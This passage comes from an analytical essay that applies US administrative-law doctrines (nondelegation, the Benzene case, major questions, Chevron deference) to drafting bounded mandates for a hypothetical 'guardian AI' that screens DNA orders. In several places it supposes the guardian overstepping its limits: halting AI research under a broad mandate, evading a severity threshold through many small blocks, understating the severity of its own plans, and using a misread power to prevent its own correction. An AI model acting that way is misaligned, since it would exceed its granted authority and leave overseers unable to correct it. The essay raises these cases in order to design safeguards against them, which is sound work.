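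Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, upheld the scheme. Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the delegated power, and its standards must let courts and the public tell whether the agency has obeyed. The more power Congress hands over, the more guidance it must give. Kagan read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and they order 500 pizzas, they haven't followed your instructions. An AI that read its task this way would avoid the mistake of the enchanted broom, which kept adding water to a full cauldron.

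But a ceiling set at what is "sufficient" for the FCC's programs limits the agency only if Congress has defined those programs. Otherwise, the FCC could raise as much as it liked by expanding them. Kagan found that Congress had defined them, because the FCC could subsidize only services that were affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by most households.

The challengers wanted a number, either a tax rate or a cap. Kagan replied that a law letting the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion would contain a number and yet constrain nothing. Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, answered in dissent that even an absurd cap would tell voters whom to blame. He considered the contributions a tax, and could find no case in which the Court had let an agency set the rate of a domestic tax. He also pointed out that the fund's spending had nearly doubled since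 1998 after inflation. (The majority started from 1999, when the programs were properly running, and found much less growth.)

Gorsuch's best point was about the statute's wording. Congress had told the FCC to "consider" whether a service was essential and widely used, and for nearly two decades the FCC had said that a service need not meet every criterion. Kagan's majority opinion held that it must, and the grant survived partly because of this narrower reading.

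Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, said his worries about broad delegations had eased because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes and now demand clear authorization for very large claims of power. Hickman and colleagues think this is probably why the revival stalled. Kavanaugh added that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign affairs. A guardian AI's backers could easily describe pandemic prevention as national security, and a court might then require the least guidance for one of the most powerful delegates ever created.

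### The Benzene case

Judges can read a limit into a worrying grant of power instead of striking it down. The leading example is the Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Congress had given the secretary of labor broad authority to set standards for safe and healthful workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used that authority to lower the limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures, from ten parts per million in workplace air to one.

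There was little direct evidence of harm at ten parts per million, and OSHA did not estimate how many leukemia cases the change would prevent. It reasoned that nobody had shown any exposure to a carcinogen to be safe, so it should assume that none was. Congress had told it to protect workers from toxic substances as far as "feasible", so it had to set the lowest limit that industry could meet and survive. This is close to the argument that a guardian AI's mission must expand, although OSHA's duty did not require limits that would ruin the industry.

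The Court threw out the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, said that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of either as unsafe. OSHA first had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit, and that a lower limit would reduce it. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

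The plurality worried that OSHA's reasoning would let it impose enormous costs over any of the many industrial substances that may cause cancer, for little or no visible benefit. Stevens thought that such a sweeping grant of power might be unconstitutional under the 1935 cases, and he preferred a reading that avoided the problem. Justice Rehnquist, the fifth vote, would have struck the provision down because he thought Congress had used the word "feasible" to avoid choosing between lives and money.

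Justice Marshall objected for the four dissenters that the plurality had invented the significant-risk requirement, and that Congress had wanted OSHA to protect workers even when the science was uncertain. The statute's text gives him considerable support, because Congress had asked for the toxic-substance standard that best ensured, so far as feasible, that no worker would suffer material harm to health. An AI trained on the case would therefore find respectable arguments both for acting on tiny risks and for leaving them alone. The threshold also proved less of an obstacle than OSHA's critics may have hoped, since in 1987 the agency adopted the same limit of one part per million, this time with estimates of the deaths it would prevent.

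### Why the delegate's own restraint is not enough

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court considered whether an agency could itself supply a limit missing from a statute, as judges had done for benzene. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In 1997 the EPA tightened its standard for ozone, a pollutant with no known harmless level. A federal appeals court objected that the EPA had no principle for choosing a level between zero and deadly smog. It sent the case back so that the EPA could make the statute constitutional by reading it more narrowly.

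The Supreme Court held that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to use only part of the power it was given. Justice Scalia explained that making this choice is itself an exercise of the lawmaking authority that Congress was not allowed to give the agency. The Court still upheld the statute. It read "requisite" to mean neither more nor less than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to specify how much pollution is too much.

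Suppose a developer gives a guardian AI a mandate to prevent pandemics by any means and relies on its good judgment to use only modest ones. On Scalia's reasoning, that judgment does not narrow the mandate. The system still has the power to close every biology laboratory, even if it chooses not to. A later version, or the same one in a more frightening situation, could choose differently under the same mandate.

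An agency picks its own reading of a statute, but a developer may have deliberately trained the AI to read mandates narrowly. In that case the delegator has set the limit, if only indirectly, and Scalia's objection is weaker. But the limit then exists only in the trained model, where nobody can read it, so it fails Kagan's test, which requires standards that courts and the public can compare with what the delegate does. The developer also can't be sure that the training worked.

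Self-restraint is still useful once the mandate itself has limits. The telecommunications statute let the FCC add its own principles if they were consistent with the rest, and Kagan saw nothing improper in an agency adding its own restraint to that of Congress. Bressman, in *Disciplining Delegation After "Whitman v. American Trucking Ass'ns"*, argues that ordinary administrative law can require agencies to state limiting standards without the constitutional doctrine. The guardian in the sample mandate could similarly have to publish its criteria for calling an order "dangerous", and its overseers could hold it to them.

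### Passing power further down

A guardian AI would probably share its work with other systems. It might run copies of itself, train smaller models to screen orders, or rely on the DNA companies' software. Lawyers call it subdelegation when a delegate passes on its power. Under an old maxim, a delegate may not delegate, but modern government would be impossible if courts applied this literally. In England, under *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), civil servants may take decisions in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for those decisions. American courts usually presume that agency heads may pass decisions to their subordinates, but look for evidence that Congress agreed before they let an agency pass decisions to outsiders.

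An AI's copy looks like a subordinate. But the rule assumes that the superior controls the subordinate and answers for its work, and a copy with its own instructions on another company's servers may be closer to an outsider. In any case, a delegate can't pass on a power it doesn't have. The acts that a guardian can authorize for an agent it creates must lie within its own set $M$:

$$M_{\text{agent}} \subseteq M.$$

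A guardian without the power to read private messages could not build a model to read them on its behalf.

American courts are stricter when Congress hands power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, including their competitors. Congress then passed a version in which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, and an agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

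The FCC's fund also relies on a private company, which estimates each quarter's costs. The company may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC for guidance whenever the rules are unclear or don't cover a situation. The same rule would be sensible for an AI's subagents. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Kagan replied that it didn't matter how often the agency rejected them, so long as they could not take effect without its approval. That standard may be good enough for estimates made under detailed FCC rules, but it is very weak for supervising AI, because an official who approved ten thousand recommendations a day without reading them would meet it.

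The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was more demanding in a 2026 decision described by Hickman and colleagues. It held that a private authority that polices horse racing was not subordinate to the Federal Trade Commission, because the authority could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose penalties before anyone in government had a say. The commission could review only the penalties, at the end. The question is not settled, since another appeals court upheld the same law in 2023 and Justice Jackson doubts that there should be a separate doctrine for private delegates at all.

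The Fifth Circuit's reasoning seems the better guide for AI agents, at least where an act is hard to undo. A human can release a wrongly blocked order the next day, and the laboratory has lost some time. But if a model wrongly searches a laboratory's files, later review can't make the information private again, so approval has to come first.

### Delegating AI governance to AIs

Caputo wants delegation to AI to be as limited as delegation to agencies, and would require people to give an AI guidance like an intelligible principle before letting it set rules or thresholds. Caputo might reserve critical risk thresholds, among other matters, for humans or for AIs under close human supervision. This is in slight tension with the suggestion that an AI could propose a company's testing threshold. The two are compatible if the reserved decision is how much danger to accept and the delegated one is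 when to look for danger more carefully.

Caputo also thinks an AI might decide how a company divides up its red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, with a human approving any huge shift. An AI might also allocate computing power among users, who might need enforceable rights if access became essential to daily life. In each case the AI would have to follow a set procedure that included giving reasons and, where it made rules, taking and responding to public comments. Such procedures help overseers who can't judge an expert's conclusions but can see whether the expert considered the evidence. Caputo suggests that people might eventually check an AI better than they can check an agency, because researchers can study the AI's internal workings and written reasoning, though this depends on methods that are still imperfect.

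Caputo acknowledges that the analysis is preliminary, that administrative law is vague and changing, and that it doesn't fit many of the problems of AI governance. Nobody has yet turned its lessons into precise rules for when to delegate. Another weakness of the nondelegation doctrine as a model is that almost every statute passes. Judges are lenient partly because they hesitate to overrule an elected legislature, and partly because they have not agreed on a stricter test that would work. Someone drafting a mandate for an AI has no such reason to be lenient, and should probably hold the draft to a much stricter standard than the courts would.

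### Is a million deaths an intelligible principle?

The sample mandate would almost certainly pass the American test. Its policy is clear, it names two powers, and "dangerous" is no vaguer than "requisite to protect the public health". Without its second sentence, the mandate would look much more like the duty OSHA claimed in the Benzene case.

The figure of a million deaths describes how bad the pathogen must be, but the mandate sets no threshold for how likely an order must be to lead to its release. Almost any order from a biology laboratory carries some tiny chance of this, so the figure, like the $5 trillion cap, is precise but doesn't limit much.

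Stevens's odds cannot simply fill the gap. Suppose that an order has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a release that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

$$10^{-9} \times 10^{6} = 10^{-3},$$

which is the same as for one worker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. A system that multiplies probability by harm would treat this order as seriously as the gasoline vapors, although its odds are those of the glass of water. Small risks also add up. If companies filled a million such orders a year, the total chance of a disaster would be about one in a thousand each year. Few people would ignore that, but the system could eliminate it only by blocking every order.

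The drafters could add a threshold, such as allowing the system to block an order only if the chance of such a release is at least one in 100,000. The right figure depends on how much delay people will accept in vaccine and other research for a given gain in safety. Caputo would presumably leave that choice to humans, and by Scalia's reasoning the system should not make it itself.

A stated probability still depends on whoever estimates it. Stevens allowed OSHA to use assumptions that erred on the side of protection, as long as reputable scientists supported them. Suppose the guardian estimates the risk of an order by multiplying five factors, and out of caution puts each one ten times too high. Its estimate is then 100,000 times too high, so a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster appears to be one in ten thousand, well over the threshold. To keep the guardian within its mandate, the drafters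 would also have to say how cautious its estimates may be and give someone else the means to check them.

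## The major questions doctrine: large powers need clear words

Judges rarely strike down a broad grant of power, but they can decline to find very large powers in it. Under the major questions doctrine, they ask whether an agency is claiming a major power, meaning one of vast economic or political significance. If so, Congress must have clearly authorized it. For an ordinary power, the agency needs only the better reading of its statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that some claims are so unusual in their history, breadth or significance that a court should hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to allow them.

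An agency that loses a major questions case keeps its statute and its everyday powers, and Congress can still grant the larger power in clearer words. The idea behind the doctrine goes back at least to the Benzene case, where four justices refused to assume, without a clear mandate, that Congress had given the secretary of labor unprecedented power over American industry.

### How courts recognize a major power

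In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules to keep cigarettes away from children. Its statute defined drugs to include articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or any function of the body, and nicotine seems to fit. But in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the agency had no power over tobacco. The FDA had said for decades that it lacked this power, and Congress had meanwhile passed six tobacco laws. If the statute had covered cigarettes, it would also have required the FDA to ban them as unsafe, which Congress plainly didn't want. Justice O'Connor added that Congress was unlikely to have delegated such an important decision in such a cryptic way. In 2009 Congress expressly gave the FDA that power.

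*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a law that let the EPA set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean ways of making each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits that coal plants could meet only by generating less electricity or supporting cleaner generation elsewhere. Six justices considered this a major power because the EPA had discovered it in an old and little-used provision, the agency had no special expertise in how the country should generate its electricity, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact something similar. Chief Justice Roberts conceded that the definition of "system" could cover the plan, but he wanted clearer authority.

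The following year, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the same six justices rejected a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The secretary of education, citing the pandemic, had relied on a law that let him "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs in an emergency. Earlier secretaries had used it for modest adjustments. Roberts said that the plan modified the rules only as the French Revolution "modified" the status of the nobility, a comparison he borrowed from Justice Scalia.

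Some of these signs of a major power would be little help with an AI. A new guardian has no history, so every power it uses is new to it. Lack of expertise would also be a weak sign, since a very capable system might know more than anyone else about electricity, medicine and education. Better guides are the size of the consequences and whether the legislature has dealt with the subject separately. Act (c) under the sample mandate, halting all AI research that could help design pathogens, looks major by both measures. The research affects medicine and much else, and legislators have been debating separate laws on AI. Act (a), blocking an order for synthetic DNA, affects one customer and is exactly what the mandate describes.

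### Protecting Congress or using common sense

The justices who apply the doctrine disagree about why it is legitimate, and the disagreement affects how much clarity they demand.

Justice Gorsuch sees the doctrine as protecting Congress's role as lawmaker. He treats it as a clear-statement rule. An official who claims an extraordinary power loses unless the statute clearly grants it, even if the official's reading is the more natural one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a tariff case, he argued that courts had long read delegated powers this way. In 1786, for example, an English court heard a complaint against the Company of Cutlers, which Parliament had empowered to regulate its members. The company had made a rule that let its officials search workshops for shoddy goods, and they had seized some forks. Lord Mansfield held that taking people's property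 was an extraordinary power, which the company would have only if Parliament had expressly given it. In an 1841 case, the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owners' credit without express authority, even to deal with a sudden emergency.

Gorsuch also gives a practical reason for requiring clear words. A private employer can withdraw an agent's authority, but Congress may find it almost impossible to take back a power that a court has read into a statute, because the president can veto the repeal. This reason seems even stronger for a guardian AI. If the system misreads its mandate as including a vast power, it may be able to use that power to stop anyone from correcting the mistake.

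Justice Barrett thinks the doctrine only helps judges find the most natural reading of a statute. In *Biden v. Nebraska* she imagined a parent who hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The trip may fit the literal words, but Barrett thought a reasonable person would understand them to cover ice cream or a movie. Likewise, a reasonable reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself.

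On this view, context can supply the missing authority. Barrett would judge the trip differently if the parent had left park tickets on the counter, mentioned a budget of $2,000, or hired the children's grandmother. An AI that reasoned this way could find authority for a large act in its overseers' habits, their budgets, or what they had let it do before.

Gorsuch replied in the tariff case that the parent's words cover the trip because rollercoasters are fun. If the trip still seems wrong, he argued, that is because people already believe that someone with borrowed authority needs clear permission to do anything extraordinary. He added that the same trip might be fine if one parent had said the words to the other. Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense alone could explain every case. She considers the Constitution part of the context for reading a statute, but thinks judges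 should not prefer a less natural reading because they want Congress to make the big decisions.

### Objections from left and right

Critics mainly object that the doctrine displaces the statute's text. Wurman (2024), in *Importance and Interpretive Questions*, collects versions of this objection from across the political spectrum. Deacon and Litman complain that even an unambiguous statute may not be enough to authorize a policy that judges consider major. Rappaport, a critic on the right, writes that the doctrine "seems like a made up interpretive method" for reaching the result the majority wants. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, made a similar complaint and added that Congress delegates broadly on purpose, partly because its members can't foresee how circumstances will change.

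Gorsuch agrees with the critics about much of this. He says that in several of the leading cases the agency had a strong argument that a sensible reading of the statute's words gave it the power. He thinks this shows that the Court was applying a real clear-statement rule, while the critics think it shows that the Court was rewriting statutes.

Critics also complain that majorness is subjective. No justice has said how many dollars or how much controversy makes a question major. The power plant rule would have cost billions, but as Kagan pointed out, the industry met the rule's emissions target even though the rule never took effect. Congress defines "major rule" in a statute that requires agencies to report such rules before they take effect. Some critics take this as evidence that Congress expects agencies to decide major questions.

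Wurman concedes that many of the criticisms are fair and defends a narrower doctrine. If a statute is ambiguous, he argues, a judge may treat the importance of the claimed power as evidence of what the statute means, because people usually speak clearly when they hand over something important. He relies on Gluck and Bressman's survey of congressional staff who draft legislation. Of those surveyed, 99% said that drafters mean agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation, but only 28% said the same of major policy questions. The survey is useful evidence about ambiguous statutes but weaker evidence about broad ones, since Wurman accepts that Congress often delegates important questions in broad language. The first sentence of the sample mandate, "Prevent the release of engineered pathogens", is broad but not especially ambiguous.

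### Asking people about the babysitter

Barrett's example depends on how ordinary people understand instructions, so researchers can test it. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum gave 475 Americans a version in which the parent says, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant read about one of five ways the babysitter might respond, said whether the response followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable it was from 1 to 7.

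| What the babysitter did | Share who saw a violation | Average reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch with the children | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and never used the credit card | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Used the card only to rent a film for the babysitter alone | 89% | 3.32 |
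| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

People thought the amusement park less reasonable than the pizza, and the alligator less reasonable still, but about nine in ten said each was consistent with the instruction. They said a babysitter who spent the money on something else had not followed it. They seem to have judged whether the babysitter obeyed more by the literal meaning of the instruction than by its purpose.

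If an AI interpreted its mandate the way most of these people interpreted the parent's instruction, it could do something very unreasonable, such as halting AI research to prevent a pandemic, and truthfully say that it had followed instructions.

The survey has some weaknesses as a test of Barrett's view. Every version of the story ended with the children having fun, and people may be more forgiving of a babysitter whose plan worked. The parent also told the babysitter to use the credit card, which Barrett's parent did not quite do. That instruction probably explains why half the participants faulted the babysitter who only played cards with the children.

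Wurman objected that the question practically forced people to say whether the babysitter had violated the literal words. He suggested asking whether the instruction authorized the trip, or whether an ordinary, reasonable person would take it to. Tobia and colleagues put versions of both questions to 445 new participants. 85% said the instruction authorized the trip, but only 57% said an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. The researchers regard this as further evidence against Barrett, since a majority still sided with the babysitter. But 57% is far below the earlier 92%, and if people divide this evenly, neither side can claim common sense. Parents gave much the same answers as everyone else when asked whether the babysitter had violated the instruction. In the alligator case, 21% saw a violation, more than before.

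The law professor Somin had defended the doctrine on grounds like Barrett's. In *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he admits that the results count against him. But he thinks the example was a poor one because a babysitter who has the children for a whole weekend already has sweeping authority and probably the parents' trust. The cost of the trip might also look small next to the sitter's pay, at $20 to $25 an hour. Congress has much less reason to trust an agency that its political opponents may soon control.

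Somin's explanation is plausible, and it is a problem for narrow AI mandates. Anyone who lets a system screen the world's DNA orders already trusts it a great deal. If trust makes people read an instruction more broadly, the system could cite its own importance as a reason to read its mandate broadly.

Squitieri (2024), in *Placing Legal Context in Context*, argues that the survey misses what judges mean by a statute's ordinary meaning. They ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader who knows the legal background would understand it, and a poll can't measure that. If so, an AI trained on judicial opinions might read a mandate more narrowly than one trained on everyday speech. But Squitieri doesn't accept Barrett's conclusion either. The president shares in making laws through the power to recommend and veto them. A well-informed reader should therefore expect presidents to win major powers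 for their agencies some of the time, and has no reason to favor Congress.

Part of Wurman's defense depends on the idea that high stakes make a text seem less clear. Tobia and colleagues also tested this idea. People read about a man named Bob who believes that his bank will be open on Saturday. When the stakes were low, 95% said that he knew it would be open. When being wrong would get him into serious trouble, 86% said so. But the stakes did not affect whether people found the bank's published opening hours clear. So an AI that had picked up ordinary reading habits might not read its mandate more carefully as the stakes rose, and its designers would have to add that caution deliberately.

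### The tariff case

In the tariff case, the justices had to interpret an emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets the president respond to an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat after declaring a national emergency. Among other things, the president may "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the Act, including 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on goods from almost every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and a group of states sued.

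On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote for the majority that "regulate" does not usually include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates trading in securities, for example, but the government admitted that the commission can't tax those trades. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually limits the rate, the duration or the procedure. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

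Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion in which Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine. He noted there that no president had used the Act to impose a tariff in almost 50 years. The best evidence that the power was major came from the government, which had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, which Congress writes broadly because it can't predict the next emergency. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student loan case. Quoting an earlier justice, he warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies under the Act were still in force, including the first, declared more than four decades earlier over the Iran hostage crisis. Roberts also said that a statute can address major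 problems without granting every major power that might help solve them.

A guardian AI's whole mandate would be an emergency statute, so this part of the case matters most for it. The system could always argue that those who asked it to prevent a disaster must have wanted it to have whatever power the disaster required. Roberts answers that the seriousness of the problem makes clear words more important. The Congressional Research Service points out that this part of the opinion isn't binding, because only three justices supported it. But six had joined the student loan opinion, so the refusal to make an exception for emergencies has more support than the vote in the tariff case suggests.

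Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The Act lists nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and 11 kinds of transaction, which combine into 99 actions a president may take. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so it would be strange if "regulate importation" did. The same method works well on the sample mandate, whose second sentence has two verbs, "screen" and "block", that both apply to orders for synthetic DNA. Halting AI research resembles neither, so a system that read the mandate as Kagan read the Act would reject (c) on that basis. It would need the major questions doctrine only if it took the mandate's first sentence to be a grant of power.

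Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought tariffs were a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971 and defended it in court under an earlier statute with the same words. Congress reused those words in 1977. Kavanaugh also found it absurd that a president could ban every import from China but not charge one dollar on any of them. He accepted the major questions doctrine, but thought the Act was clear enough to satisfy it and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs in any case.

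Kavanaugh's point about the one-dollar tariff has force. A guardian AI with the power to block an order could similarly argue that it may also do something milder, such as releasing the order on condition that the laboratory installs a camera. The majority replied that a tariff differs from a ban in kind, not just in degree. Likewise, a camera in the laboratory would give the AI a power of surveillance that blocking an order does not.

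The legal scholar Levin thinks the tariff case weakened the major questions doctrine. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, he notes that Roberts never said he would have decided differently without the doctrine, and calls Barrett's support for it "nominal at best". But the three dissenters also call it an important rule, and with Roberts and Gorsuch they would make five votes for it in a domestic case.

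### A threshold that rises with severity

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a rule for AI agents in workplaces that has much the same structure as the doctrine. The agent may perform an act $a$ on its own only if

$$\Pr(a \text{ is authorized} \mid \text{what the agent knows}) \ge \alpha(R(a)),$$

where $R(a)$ is a score for how severe the act is, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. An act counts as authorized only if the agent has understood the task, relied on permitted evidence, used a permitted method, and has the authority to act. When the agent is at the boundary of what it may do, it must ask. Beyond the boundary it must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing. Armesto and Kolb present this as a conceptual framework, and they have not tested it.

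Suppose that the drafters of the sample mandate set the threshold at 0.80 for an act that delays one customer and that a human can reverse within a day. For an act that stops work across a whole field, they set it at 0.999. (All the numbers here are invented.)

For act (a), an unknown buyer orders a sequence that closely matches a dangerous virus. The guardian is 99% sure that it has understood its task, 95% sure of its evidence, 99% sure of its method and 99% sure of its authority. If these are independent, its confidence that the block is authorized is

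$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.92,$$

which is above 0.80, so it blocks the order.

Whether the guardian may perform act (c) depends almost entirely on whether the first sentence of the mandate grants power or only states an aim. Suppose the guardian assigns a 30% chance that it grants power, far below the required 99.9%, and a clever argument then raises its estimate to 60%. A system that acted on the best reading of its mandate would now halt the research, but the threshold rule would still forbid the guardian to do so, even at 95%. The guardian would need something like a sentence in the mandate saying that it may halt AI research.

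The inequality also shows how Barrett's view differs from Gorsuch's. Barrett treats the size of a power as evidence about what the drafters meant, so a larger power lowers the probability on the left, while for Gorsuch it raises the threshold on the right. The babysitter survey suggests that designers shouldn't rely on the left side alone, since people who doubted that the alligator was reasonable still thought the instruction allowed it.

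The threshold is more gradual than the modern doctrine, in which a question is either major or not. In that respect it is closer to *Entick v. Carrington*, the 1765 case about a search of a writer's papers. Gorsuch quotes a report of Lord Camden's judgment that the law behind a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant".

A guardian could still get around the rule in small steps. Suppose it blocks one order after another from laboratories that use AI to design proteins. Each block delays one customer and passes the 0.80 test, but 20,000 of them might halt much of the research that (c) would halt directly. If the guardian has misunderstood "dangerous", it will also repeat that mistake with every block. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a separate condition for the cumulative risk of a sequence of acts. The guardian would have to score the severity of its whole policy of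 blocking such orders, as well as the severity of each block.

### When waiting is dangerous

Doing nothing is often unsafe for a guardian against catastrophes, but a rule that makes a system hesitate before severe acts treats it as safe. Almost half of people in the babysitter survey thought the sitter who never used the card had violated the instruction, and a guardian that let a dangerous order through would fail at its job much more seriously.

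Suppose that an order contains an unfamiliar sequence, and the guardian is only 75% confident that it is allowed to block it. Because this is below the 80% threshold, it asks a human, but the company ships the DNA before anyone answers. If there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the order would lead to the release of a pathogen that kills a million people, the expected death toll from waiting was 1,000, whereas a mistaken block would have delayed a laboratory by a day.

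An obvious remedy is to include the cost of inaction in the threshold. Let $H$ be the harm done if the guardian acts without authority, and $B$ the loss if it holds back when it did have authority. If $p$ is its confidence that it has authority, acting is better on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, or

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If $H$ is 999 times $B$, the guardian needs to be more than 99.9% confident, as in the strict version of the rule for (c). If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the guardian believes the catastrophe it would prevent is ten times as bad as overstepping its authority, the threshold falls to $1/11$, or about 9%. The threshold keeps falling as the imagined disaster gets worse, and a guardian can nearly always imagine a very bad one, so the mission-creep argument applies in full again.

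Armesto and Kolb's threshold depends only on how severe the act is. This avoids the problem, but it means the guardian must sometimes stand by. The drafters can make that less dangerous by giving the guardian mild powers it may use on weaker grounds. The 1977 emergency statute, for instance, lets the president block a transaction during an investigation. The sample mandate could let the guardian hold any order for 48 hours, at a threshold of 0.50, while a person reviews it. The unfamiliar order would then wait, and a mistake would do little harm.

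This works much less well for (c). Even a two-day halt to AI research would disrupt a great many people's work, and the guardian could keep renewing it, as presidents have renewed states of emergency for decades. If the drafters think such a halt might be necessary, they should decide in advance who may order it. Otherwise they have to accept that the guardian will not order one, even when a halt would be right.

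### Misjudged severity

The threshold rule also fails if the guardian misjudges the severity of an act. It might describe (c) as "pausing access to a category of design software" and score it like a delayed order. The threshold would then drop from 0.999 to 0.80, and the guardian could act on an argument that made it 85% confident of its authority. It could also overrate severity. If it scored every block of a vaccine laboratory's order as a grave act, it might hardly ever block one.

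The critics' complaint that majorness is subjective applies here at least as strongly. The justices had months of argument in the power plant case and still disagreed about how much the plan would have changed. In the tariff case, the government boasted about the size of the tariffs, which made the question easy. A guardian that wanted to act and knew about the threshold would have a reason to play down the size of its plans.

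The drafters could define classes of severity in the mandate so that the guardian does not do the scoring. The classes could be based on features that other people can check, such as how many people an act affects, whether a human can undo it within a day, and whether it involves a listed power like searching private files or closing a laboratory. Fixed classes would produce some odd results, like a president being allowed to ban imports but not to charge a one-dollar tariff on them, but these may be worth accepting when the delegate is this powerful.

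Defining the classes doesn't make the guardian's confidence reliable, though. To check whether a system is right 99.9% of the time when it reports 99.9% confidence, its overseers would need thousands of similar decisions with known answers. They might eventually have that many for blocking DNA orders, but nobody will for halting a field of research. For acts of that size, the drafters should therefore require express words rather than rely on the guardian's estimate of what they probably meant.

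## Judicial deference: who decides what an unclear mandate means

Even if a mandate requires explicit authorization for the largest acts, someone has to decide whether its wording is explicit enough. If the guardian decides, the limit restrains it only as far as it thinks it should. A court or human panel could decide instead, but the limit would then depend on people who know far less about pathogens than the guardian does. American judges discuss this problem as one of deference, which means a court's acceptance of an agency's reading of the law, or finding of fact, that the court might not have reached itself.

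The power to interpret a limit is partly the power to set it, because the set $M$ of authorized acts depends on how one reads the mandate. Let $R$ be the readings that a reasonable lawyer could defend, and let $M_r$ be the acts that reading $r$ allows. If a court accepts any reasonable reading, the delegate can pick whichever one permits what it wants to do, so the acts open to it are

$$M_{\text{deference}} = \bigcup_{r \in R} M_r.$$

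If the court instead chooses a single best reading $r^*$, the delegate has only $M_{r^*}$. The difference is likely to be bigger when the mandate is vaguer. A guardian with the right to choose the reading could treat the first sentence of the sample mandate as a grant of power and allow itself to halt AI research.

### The two steps of *Chevron*

For 40 years American courts gave agencies something close to this right. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution in some areas. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install a dirtier piece of equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. An environmental group argued that each piece of equipment was a source. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court found that Congress had not settled the question, and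 it upheld the EPA's reading.

Courts turned the decision into a two-step test. At step one, judges used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had answered the precise question. If it had, its answer bound everyone. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept, at step two, any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have chosen another. They presumed that Congress would rather leave ambiguities to the agency, which has experts and answers to an elected president.

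An agency could also change its reading of a law. Justice Gorsuch gives the example of a law on broadband internet, in an opinion that Hickman and colleagues excerpt. The Supreme Court upheld the Bush administration's reading as reasonable, the Obama and Trump administrations each replaced the rule, and the Biden administration announced that it would do so again. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* finds that such "whiplash" was less common than the Court has suggested, at least for rules that agencies made after public comment. A guardian with the same freedom could still change its reading of its mandate from year to year to suit its plans.

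### The delegate's view of its own jurisdiction

The hardest case for deference is an agency's interpretation of its own authority. For example, Congress told local governments to decide on applications for wireless towers "within a reasonable period of time". The FCC declared that this usually meant 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing tower and 150 days for anything else. Two Texas cities argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret that provision.

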